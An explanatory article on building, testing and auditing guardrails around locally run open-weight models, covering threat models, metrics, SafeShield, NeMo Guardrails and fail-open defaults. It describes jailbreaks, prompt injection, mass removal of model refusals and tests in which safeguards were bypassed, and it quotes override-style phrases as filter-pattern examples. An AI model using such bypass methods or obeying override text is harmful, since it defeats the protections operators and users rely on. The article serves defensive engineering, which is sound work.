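# Safety guardrails for locally run open-weight language models: how they are built, tested and reviewed

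## Running an open-weight model locally, and whom a guardrail can protect

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow a prompt. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all use this operation. Most people use such models through a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where a company runs the model on computers it controls and sends back the answers. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Local deployment* means running a model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the model and decides which checks to place around it, such as a hobbyist with a laptop or a hospital with its own server room.

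A *guardrail*, or safety layer, is software outside the model that checks prompts, responses or actions and can block them. Companies that run hosted services build and staff their own guardrails. Local operators usually start with none, and many write their own, which range from a list of forbidden words to a second language model that checks the first one's output. A guardrail's usefulness depends heavily on whom it is meant to stop.

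### What the operator downloads

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers (usually billions of them) by which a neural network multiplies its inputs at each layer. Training adjusts them until the network predicts text well, so they hold everything the model has learned, including any tendency to refuse harmful requests. Open-source releases include more than the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, such as Pythia and OLMo, and counts Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases, and none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An operator can therefore run and alter such a model without being able to look up what text it was trained on.

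Running an open-weight model requires a program called a runtime, such as llama.cpp or Ollama, which are both popular and free. Ollama also downloads models from a catalogue and opens an address on the machine to which other programs can send prompts. The runtime loads the weights into memory, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the network to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker. No step in this loop checks whether the text is harmful, so a guardrail has to run before or after the loop, or inside it if it is to stop an answer midway.

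Memory usually determines which model an operator can run. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Quantisation*, storing the parameters at lower precision so the model fits on smaller hardware, is therefore routine, though it can weaken a model's safety training. Some models are small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from such a model without a phone signal. Others need data-centre hardware, including GLM-5.3, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights fill 141 files (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*).

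People accept these limits mostly for the sake of privacy, cost and control. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists leaked company data, exposed intellectual property and breaches of privacy law (GDPR in Europe and HIPAA's health-data rules in the US) as the main deterrents to hosted models for organisations. Keeping prompts on site avoids much of this risk, and answers may also come faster. Mozilla put the best open model of September 2026 three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. Those are list prices for hosted access. A local operator pays for hardware and electricity instead, and saves money only with enough use.

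Control is harder to value in money. Vonk, who runs models on a personal laptop, values that nobody can withdraw, reprice or quietly change a local model. Operators sometimes also have good reasons for wanting to avoid a provider's refusals. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

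### What stays behind with the hosted service

The refusal that got in Hugging Face's way is one of several safeguards a provider can use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes others, including classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of a usage policy. The provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after its April 2025 update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. The company cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month, because existing copies keep working. Users of open-weight models can also remove the safety controls and run the result without any commercial provider, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates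 AI hacking threat* (2026).

The download does include the *built-in refusal*, the model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai announced three safeguards for GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The training is in the weights, but screening and monitoring are software around the model, so they protect a user only where somebody runs them.

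Refusals and guardrails can look the same to a user, but a refusal is produced by the same network that writes the answers. No line of code holds the rule, so an operator who wants it stricter for a school and looser for a hospital has to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, with no guarantee that the change will work. A model's tendency to refuse can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning (further training on new examples) brought out harmful behaviour even when the new examples were benign. A guardrail is a separate component, so the operator can read its settings, log its decisions, swap it for another and measure it on its own.

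### Four ways to count errors

Measuring a guardrail starts with a set of prompts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 of them through a filter, with these invented results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks: 45 of 900, or 5%. Developers often report a single figure, *F1*, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision here is 80 of 125, or 64%, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

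F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A filter that blocked all 1,000 prompts would have perfect recall, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18.

F1 can mislead because it depends on precision, which varies with the share of harmful prompts in the test set. If the same filter is used where one prompt in a hundred is harmful, then out of 10,000 prompts it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Recall and false positive rate stay the same, but precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore of little use for judging which filter is better.

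The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response, and it describes the model and guardrail together. If a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful prompts (a recall of 80%) and the model refuses 14 of the remaining 20, 6 prompts succeed and the rate is 6%. If the model is replaced with a version that never refuses, all 20 succeed and the rate rises to 20%, while the filter's recall stays at 80%. A guardrail's recall therefore does not measure the safety of the whole system, and an attack success rate applies only to the model tested.

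### Who needs protecting, and from whom

These numbers mean little without a threat model, which specifies whom a defence protects, against whom, and what that opponent can do. Four situations cover most local deployments.

In the simplest case, someone runs a model for personal use, and the danger is the model's own mistakes, such as giving a wrong drug dose or, when it runs as an agent, deleting the wrong folder. The user is also the operator and wants the guardrail to work, so nobody is trying to defeat it. The guardrail needs good recall on ordinary errors and a false positive rate low enough that the user doesn't turn it off. It also has to be designed to detect these errors, since a filter built to spot requests for weapons will let a wrong dose through.

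A guardrail can protect users when someone else operates the model. If a parent sets up a homework helper, or a shop adds a support assistant to its website, the guardrail protects the child or the customer from what the system might produce. Either may try to get around it, for example with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model give what it was trained to refuse. But the protection holds as long as they can only type into a text box and cannot edit the filter or start the runtime without it. A teenager with the administrator password can do both, and is therefore an operator. Companies are in a similar position with their own staff, who may use an internal model through a web page while another department controls the server.

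A model that summarises web pages or sorts email reads text written by strangers. That text may contain a *prompt injection*, hidden instructions meant to override those of the user or operator. The danger grows if the model can send messages or run commands. A guardrail can help protect the operator because the attacker has no access to the machine and the operator has good reason to keep the guardrail running. These attacks are harder to block than the requests the homework filter handles, because an attacker who guesses which open-weight model and public filter the operator uses can download both and test attacks in private.

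Finally, the public may need protection from an operator who downloads a model to write malware or run a fraud. A guardrail can't provide that protection, because it is a program on the operator's own computer, and the operator can close it, delete it or send prompts straight to the runtime. Casper and colleagues call such outside filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models but trivial for users to disable. For that reason, they leave output filters off their list of safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. Better accuracy doesn't help, because a hostile operator can disable a filter with 99% recall as easily as one with 80%.

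A local guardrail restrains people who can only send text to the system, but not people who can change the system. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model over the internet controls the machine, so it can screen its customers' requests much as the developer of a closed model does. Its customers can still download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

### Can safety survive in a model that its owner controls?

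Contributors to online AI safety forums have argued over whether protection can be built into a model so deeply that its owner cannot remove it. One proposal for open models would track a "safety state" during use. A commenter who shared the worry about criminals running local models liked the idea but objected that people with decent technical skill could defeat the tracking in any form. A reader on another forum had already made the same objection more harshly. The proposer replied that this weakness was among the possible problems listed in the post, and that there were ideas for addressing it, which a later post might describe.

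The objection looks decisive against an owner determined to defeat the guardrail. Any record that such a defence consults has to be on the machine or in the model's output, and the owner controls both. A sealed device that runs only approved software would avoid this problem, but the manufacturer would then control the machine, and the user would no longer have local deployment in the full sense. The proposal still has some value in the other situations. A record of how a long conversation has drifted could help a parent or a shop, since neither wants to tamper with it.

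Another argument for built-in safety is that it makes misuse harder. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so they aim only to make harmful changes sufficiently onerous. They see more promise in filtering the training data so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. The evidence they collect is mixed. Filtering markedly reduced what models know about biological risks in some experiments, but one implementation had little effect on gpt-oss. The effect seems more durable when developers remove a whole scientific domain than when they try to shape a simple tendency such as refusing. Hacking is an awkward case for filtering because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it. Developers do all of this work before release, and a local operator cannot do it.

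Another weakness of friction is that it has to stop everyone, because one skilled person who gets past it can upload the modified model for others to use.

### Models with their refusals removed

People have removed safeguards from open-weight models on a large scale. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The figure is rough because it counts uploads, which can include several versions of one model, and omits any upload that its maker did not label. It also doesn't show how many people use the models or what they use them for.

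Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly cover models that simply lack refusals. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar marketing and did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but still sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. The developer of one removal tool replies that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". Both can cite real users in support, and Hugging Face's own emergency in July shows that a defender may need answers that a cautious model will not give.

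The argument matters more as the models improve. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows from release day until the next release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

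Government testers found a similar gap in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. These results are for the largest open models. Most people who build a guardrail at home are guarding a weaker model, because any model that fits on a laptop is less capable than these.

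GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models, published its analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because of such abilities. After Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals, it turned down 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

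Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. However, Vonk notes that two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic does not give its customers, so only the third, which had a 64% success rate on GLM-5.3, could be tried on Claude. Much of the contrast comes from who holds the weights, and only some of it from how well each company trained its model to refuse. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and profits if readers conclude that closed models are safer. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" omits that Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after launch to finish safety testing and hardening. Still, the refusals were removed, and modified copies were online within days of the release.

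Z.ai defended the release by arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and open-source developers, not only the few organisations that closed laboratories select. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can also help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

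## Where the checks sit and how a decision stops the model

An operator who wants more protection than a model's own refusals provide has to decide where to put the checks and what should happen when one finds a problem. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, treat these choices as a design problem in their own right. Their system, SafeShield, came out of the University of Texas at Austin and the chip company AMD. It arranges existing kinds of filters and classifiers, with no new detector, around Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters.

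The rules and thresholds are in files that the operator controls, so they stay in place when the operator swaps the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a clinic runs SafeShield over its own leaflets, and a patient asks how many hours to leave between two doses of a painkiller. SafeShield creates a record for the request, with an identifier and a time. It handles each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so it isn't designed to detect harm that only shows over several messages.

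*Admission* determines whether a request may enter. SafeShield first compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it immediately if it matches. Otherwise, SafeShield rejects the request if it matches a list of forbidden patterns or if a small classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flags it. After a rejection, the model never runs. Checking the harmless list first reduces false alarms, but a harmful request that matches that list is admitted without reaching the classifier.

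*Routing* assigns a handling policy to an admitted request. SafeShield converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar examples in a collection the operator has sorted by intent. A language model uses those examples to classify the request's intent, which determines the handling. For instance, if a message suggests a risk of self-harm, SafeShield can add an instruction that alerts the answering model to that risk.

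For the *evidence* decision, SafeShield searches the clinic's leaflets and adds to the prompt any passages whose match scores meet a threshold. If none do, the model answers from its training alone. A clinic that would rather give no answer about doses than an unsupported one would have to write that rule itself.

Qwen now writes an answer, and *release* determines whether the patient receives it. One check screens for forbidden material, and another looks for harmful meaning that fixed rules can miss. A consistency check generates several more answers with different random settings and measures how well they agree, because invented facts tend to change between attempts. If the answer drew on leaflets, the model also checks whether the leaflets support it. SafeShield replaces an answer that fails with a safe alternative.

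Each decision, whether a pass or a block, goes into a log that Zhou and colleagues call a Decision Trace, along with the rule or score behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome. In one sample record, a rule against overriding instructions blocks a request about bomb-making in 0 milliseconds. In another, a question about the capital of France passes with the verdict "safe" and the intent "general question", and the user gets an answer after 917 milliseconds.

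### How much the checks block

Zhou and colleagues tested SafeShield's filtering on 400 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, half of them harmful. They compared SafeShield with Qwen alone and with NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, set up around the same model.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% | 83.75% |
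| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |
| SafeShield | 88.0% | 89.5% | 88.75% |

SafeShield stopped 176 of the 200 harmful prompts, 38 more than Qwen alone. It also stopped 21 of the 200 harmless prompts, compared with 3 for Qwen alone. Whether stopping more harmful prompts justifies stopping more harmless ones depends on how often harmful prompts arrive.

The NeMo figure of 52% is strange. Qwen can still refuse harmful prompts itself, so adding a guardrail should not lower the share blocked. Perhaps the scoring treated refusals differently, or the extra instructions made Qwen less likely to refuse. NeMo is also a toolkit with many possible checks, and the 52% comes from only one configuration.

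Another experiment tested SafeShield with parts removed, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. The rejection column includes the model's own refusals as well as blocks.

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Harmful prompts rejected | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full SafeShield | 0.25% | 99.5% | 297 ms |
| Without input check | 6.75% | 81.2% | 4,008 ms |
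| Without output check | 0.25% | 99.5% | 286 ms |
| Without either | 16.5% | 71.8% | 2,436 ms |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 15.75% | 84.2% | 2,465 ms |

The input check provided nearly all the protection here. One request in 400 succeeded against the full system, and removing the output check did not change that. But when the input check was missing, the output check still cut the number of successes from 66 to 27. The output check is a backup, and it had little left to catch in this test because most HarmBench requests are recognisable as harmful from the prompt.

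The rejection rates may help explain NeMo's result. Qwen rejected 84.2% of the requests on its own but only 71.8% inside SafeShield with both safety checks removed. That version still ran routing and retrieval, which could add text to the prompt, and the added text may have weakened the model's refusals.

The full system was faster than the bare model because rejecting a prompt early saves the time of writing an answer. That advantage depends on every prompt being harmful. A harmless question goes through all the stages, and the one about France took three times the average in the table.

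Zhou and colleagues also tested some components separately:

- **Routing** chose the right one of 77 intents for 82.7% of 2,002 banking questions, about the same as NeMo (82.9%) and far above Qwen without examples (27.8%).
- **Retrieval** put the right passage in the top three for all 400 questions, though each search covered only ten passages. Answers were faithful to the passages 89.5% of the time, against 82.0% with NeMo.
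- **The consistency check** was weaker. On 400 answers, 64 of them containing invented facts, it scored 0.723 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Given one invented and one correct answer, it would rank the invented one as less stable about 72% of the time.

### A rejection has to stop something

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the admission check but no longer let its verdict stop a request from reaching the model. They reused the 400 Helpful-Harmless prompts and switched off the consistency and faithfulness checks throughout to keep them from affecting the comparison. In the normal version, a rejection at admission ended the request. In the altered version, the check reached and logged the same verdict, but the request still went to the model.

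The number of harmful requests intercepted fell from 163 to 108 out of 200 (81.5% to 54.0%). The model's refusals and the remaining output checks presumably account for those 108. The number of harmless requests turned away hardly changed (20 and 19), so the later stages produce almost as many false alarms without the admission stage.

On 70 prompts, only one of the two versions was correct: the normal version on 62 and the altered one on 8. If enforcement made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100 billion tries. But the admission entries in both logs are the same, so an operator who read only those entries could not tell which version was running.

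*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a language model, and found the same fault in Skyvern, a program that operates a web browser. A policy check denied a click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the verdict. Across all the programs, 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, and only 5.3% met every requirement the study set. Those requirements are partly a matter of judgement, since AI agents derived them from a description of what each call was for and human reviewers checked the result.

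A check can also fail because it lacks information. Zhou and colleagues tested SafeShield on 200 questions that it answered from retrieved passages. In one version, they withheld those passages from the output check, while retrieval, generation and the check itself still ran. Correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. The answers that got through were about as faithful as before (95.5%, compared with 95.8%), so the check's mistakes without the passages were mostly blocking good answers. In the clinic, about a third of patients would get the fallback message, often when the leaflet had the answer.

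With all its components connected, SafeShield handled 498 of 600 cases correctly in a broader test that Zhou and colleagues assembled from public collections and their own additions. It did best on questions that can lead a model to invent facts (102 of 105) and on harmless controls (42 of 45). It handled 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests correctly, and 75 of 90 cases that depended on retrieval. It did worst on output safety (84 of 120), where the decision often required a value judgement, for example about a comparison between protected groups. SafeShield also blocked 104 of 107 disguised or reworded harmful prompts that the team wrote. Zhou and colleagues present this as a diagnostic and do not claim that it guarantees coverage. They also list their reliance on one main model and one retrieval set-up as a limitation.

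### Setting up and testing NeMo Guardrails

In NeMo Guardrails, the operator chooses the checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, and lists them in a file called config.yml according to when they run. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents, dialog rails that steer a conversation, execution rails around actions, and output rails for the answer. A rail can be a list of patterns, a trained classifier, a Python function or a question to a language model. The self-check in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* prompts a language model to say whether a message should be blocked, and a "yes" leads to a refusal. An operator who can run only one small model may end up using it to judge its own input.

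The operator can test these rules before connecting any model. According to *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, a NeMo server has one address that only checks text and another that also generates an answer, with rails applied before and after generation. A September 2026 Red Hat tutorial uses the checking address on a laptop, without a graphics card or a main model. The operator writes a configuration, starts the server, sends it prompts and reads back "allowed" or "blocked", then changes the configuration and repeats the test.

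The first configuration, a single forbidden phrase, missed a slightly altered version of it. A list of 35 patterns judged 5 of 13 prompts correctly. It missed four subtler attacks and blocked four harmless questions, including one about putting a laptop into recovery mode. A small classifier judged 12 correctly and took about 90 milliseconds per prompt. The comparison favours the classifier because the author chose eight of the prompts to expose the pattern list's weaknesses. The author also warns in the tutorial that 13 prompts are too few for any conclusion. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts after every change is still a good habit.

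The order of the rails also matters because NeMo normally runs input rails one after another. A fast pattern list at the front can reject a prompt before a slower classifier runs. If one rail masks names or card numbers, NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* advises running it before any rail that needs the masked text. A rail that ran at the same time as the masking would receive the original text.

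NeMo can also start the input check and the answer at the same time, an experimental feature called speculative generation. If the check rejects the prompt before the answer is complete, NeMo cancels the answer. If the answer is ready first, NeMo holds it until the check finishes and discards it if the prompt is rejected. The user gets a refusal whenever the check rejects the prompt. This hides the check's delay when the two can run in parallel, but on a laptop they may compete for the same processor, which could remove much of the gain.

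### In the application, in a proxy or in the runtime

NeMo can run as a library inside an application or as a separate server, and the same rules cover different traffic in each position.

A check inside the application has the most information to work with. It can use the user's identity and distinguish the user's words from the text of a document. But it covers only the calls that the programmer sends through it. If another program on the machine sends prompts straight to Ollama's local address, the check doesn't run. Coverage can be incomplete even within one application. Weng and colleagues found 101 cases, across 28 of the 40 programs, in which a check worked on the main path through the code but not on some other path.

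A local proxy is a separate program that receives requests at its own address, checks them and forwards them to the runtime. It can serve every application on the machine. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a service that analyses security logs started using a proxy with only a change of address and no change to its code. A proxy cannot check requests sent directly to the runtime, so the operator should make the runtime reachable only from the proxy.

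Some traffic can also pass through a proxy unchecked. LiteLLM, a proxy that gives applications access to many models, has guardrails off by default on its pass-through endpoints, and the operator has to turn them on, according to *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes another setting that excludes the results of tool calls from the scan. Those results could include a web page or an email that an agent has just fetched, along with any prompt injection hidden in it.

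A check inside the runtime covers every application that uses that runtime, including those that bypass the proxy. It can also act between tokens without sending each piece of text to another program. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar design for large gateways, which handles streamed answers inside the proxy to avoid a network trip for each of their thousands of pieces. A runtime check does not cover a second runtime on the same machine. It also has less context, because the application has usually combined the user's words, the documents and its own instructions into one prompt by then. An operator who has modified the runtime's code must also reapply the change to each new version.

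None of these positions covers everything an agent can do with a model's output. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. They ran 15 fixed actions, covering four of those routes, under different arrangements of controls and compared each control's log with a record from the operating system's kernel, the core that manages files, programs and network connections. One arrangement, which combined permission checks inside the agent program with a gateway in front of its tools, checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, went ahead without a check.

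ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, by contrast checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which supports Toyoda and colleagues' advice to combine controls at different layers. They counted only whether an action reached a check, and the check could still make the wrong decision.

### When a check gives no answer

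A guard model sometimes runs out of memory, takes too long or returns text that the surrounding program cannot interpret. A *fail-closed* system then blocks the request, while a *fail-open* system lets it through. The choice comes up often on a small machine, where the guard and the main model share the same memory.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens coding agents' prompts for confidential data, is fail-closed, meaning that it blocks a prompt when the check itself fails. This happens if its classifier does not answer within 10 seconds, the connection fails, or the reply is unreadable or contains an unknown verdict. The reasoning is that a leak cannot be undone, while a wrong block only inconveniences a developer. Someone who uses a local model for a low-risk task, such as finding recipes, could reasonably let prompts through when the check fails.

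If an operator doesn't choose what happens when a guardrail fails, the default applies, and defaults differ even within one product. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* connector blocks requests when the guardrail fails, whereas its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* connector lets them through. According to Mend's *Error handling*, Mend's library also continues by default and records the failure so the application can detect it. In NeMo, the behaviour depends on the rail, and operators must define it for any action they write themselves.

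Operators can set LiteLLM's generic connector to fail open, letting requests through, either only when the guardrail is unreachable or after any error. With the broader setting, only a readable "blocked" verdict stops a request, and LiteLLM logs each bypass as critical. Operators can also have LiteLLM retry a check that timed out. With a five-second limit and one retry, the user waits at most about ten seconds before the failure rule applies.

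Fail-open code in one layer can disable a fail-closed layer behind it. Weng and colleagues found an example in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether an action complies with a security policy. Five of the check's six exit paths approve the action, including those for an empty or unreadable reply. Two later guards would block the action if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary approval instead. The study found fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 programs. Operators can test for it in their own systems by stopping the guard and sending a prompt, and NVIDIA also recommends testing timeouts and malformed results.

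### What to record, and how to check the log

An operator who wants a guardrail's verdict without blocking anything can use LiteLLM's logging-only mode, which scans a conversation after the answer has been sent and records whether the guardrail would have intervened. This deliberately recreates the unenforced condition in SafeShield's experiment. Running the mode on real traffic for a week would show how many harmless requests a new rule would block. By default, LiteLLM does not scan the answer if it has flagged the prompt, so the operator does not learn whether the answer was also harmful. A separate setting makes it scan both.

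NeMo can record which rails ran, which models they called and how long everything took. NVIDIA warns that a record does not automatically include a reason or the policy version. The operator should add the version so that people can later tell which rules were in force when a block occurred. SafeShield's trace is meant to show the stage at which an error first appeared, including in the 102 of 600 test cases that SafeShield got wrong, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether human auditors find the trace usable.

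Logs create their own privacy risk. SafeShield's sample records contain the full prompt, so a clinic that chose local deployment to protect its patients would still be storing their questions. NeMo leaves prompts and answers out of its tracing data unless the operator chooses to include them. Its masking rails do not mask data in the application's other logs, which need their own limits on access and storage time.

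A log also omits requests that never reached a check, so Toyoda and colleagues verify a control's own records rather than taking them on trust. Before each run, they send an action that the policy must deny, and they continue only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. A local operator can do much the same each time the system starts by adding a harmless test phrase to the forbidden list and sending it through each route that an application uses. If the check runs before generation, each attempt should produce a refusal and a log entry, and the runtime should show no sign of having generated an answer.

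## Filters that independent developers build: rules, similarity search and small classifiers

Many applications have no checks in any of these positions. The developer of Sentinel Protocol, a free proxy that screens traffic to language models, reviewed about 38 codebases over four months and published a count of their safeguards in a HackerNoon article. Fourteen sent the user's text straight to the model and returned the reply unchecked. Another 21 relied on a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application places before the user's message) telling the model not to respond to harmful queries. Three ran simple patterns over the input, usually ones meant to catch attacks on databases, and none checked the output. The count is anecdotal, since the codebases were client work, open-source projects and code shared by friends, and the developer was promoting a tool to fill the gap.

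A model receives its system prompt as text, not as an enforced limit. The runtime joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens, with markers between them, and the network computes the next token from all of it. Training makes the model give the system prompt extra weight, so an instruction to decline unrelated questions often works. But no code checks the answer against the instruction, and a user's message or a retrieved web page can make the model less likely to follow it. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor*, a tutorial that imitates Google's commercial filter of that name, draws a similar distinction between off-topic sums, which a system prompt may deal with, and attacks on the system prompt itself, which need a layer underneath the model. A filter in code can end the request before the model runs. It can still misjudge the prompt, and how often it does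 so depends largely on how it classifies prompts.

### Weighted phrase rules

Independent developers mostly combine phrase rules, similarity search, small trained classifiers, and a general language model used as a judge. llm-fw, a proxy on GitHub that is free for noncommercial use, has all four. It runs on the user's machine and is fail-closed by default. Its built-in list covers hosted services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so someone who runs a local model has to add the runtime's address or call the filter as a library.

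The rules take the text of a request as input. llm-fw first cleans the text by removing accents, replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets and decoding common encodings. It then compares the result with a list of patterns, each of which has a weight, and adds up the weights of those that match:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of pattern i, and mᵢ is 1 if the pattern matches and 0 otherwise. The filter blocks any request that scores 50 or more. In one of the project's examples, a prompt tells the model to drop its instructions (40 points) and to act as an unrestricted assistant (20 points), so it scores 60 and is blocked. A prompt with only the first phrase scores 40 and moves on to the next check. Scoring takes under a millisecond, and the log can include the patterns that matched.

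Rules work best on data with a fixed form. LLM FFW, a separate project that uses only deterministic rules, redacts payment card numbers that pass the Luhn check. The check doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is a multiple of 10. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so most order numbers that look like card numbers fail the check and are not redacted. llm-fw also uses the Luhn check. To find passwords, it looks for long strings next to words such as "password" and requires more than 4 bits of entropy per character, which takes at least 17 different characters.

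Phrase lists miss harmful requests that are worded differently, and they also block harmless ones. indepth.dev's tutorial blocks the phrase "how to synthesize" outright, which would stop a student who asks how to synthesize the findings of several papers. Sentinel Protocol's first output filter flagged any answer that mentioned "execute", "delete" or "password", even if the answer was warning against something. Its developer then had to reduce the score when the surrounding words sounded educational or cautionary.

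Phrase lists also miss most attacks that their developers haven't seen. *Separating Detection Authority From Enforcement Authority in LLM Security* (2026) reports a test of llm-trust-guard, an open-source package with 174 patterns in 11 languages. The patterns caught 96.9% of 65 attacks that the package's developer had written, but only 8.7% of 1,000 real jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from Reddit, Discord and jailbreak forums. They also blocked 3.6% of harmless prompts. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks like these, the filter would catch about 9 of them and block about 356 harmless prompts.

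The article's summary gives an F1 of 0.487, but that cannot be the score on the jailbreak sample, because a recall of 8.7% limits F1 to 0.16 even with perfect precision. On two smaller outside collections, the patterns caught 80% of 35 injection prompts from a testing tool and 9.1% of 11 Chinese attacks from a security competition.

CloneGuard, a filter for coding agents, has a similar weakness. According to its *Evaluation Results*, 240 rules had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 23.3%. On that test set, a block was usually right, but a pass was weak evidence that the text was harmless.

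### Two small tests of deterministic filters

A filter that always returns the same result for the same prompt is easier to debug than a model whose results may vary. This is the main selling point of Newton, a prompt validator for Apple devices. *Pre-inference AI Safety Governor for FoundationModels (Swift, On-Device)*, a post by its developer on Apple's developer forum, introduces version 1.3. Newton checks each prompt before it reaches the model, assigns it a phase and a confidence score, and records a trace. Only prompts that reach phase 9 go through.

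The post claims auditable, repeatable safety and reports that Newton caught 33 of 35 adversarial prompts (94.3%), a test set with only two or three prompts for each of the 14 categories. It reports no test on harmless prompts, which matters more here than for most filters because several categories include ordinary requests. One covers asking the assistant to make a decision, another asking it to cite an official report, and a third statements such as "I hate myself". A filter that blocks these could turn away a lot of normal conversation, and a person in distress would get an error message. Determinism doesn't solve this problem, because the filter would make the same mistakes every time.

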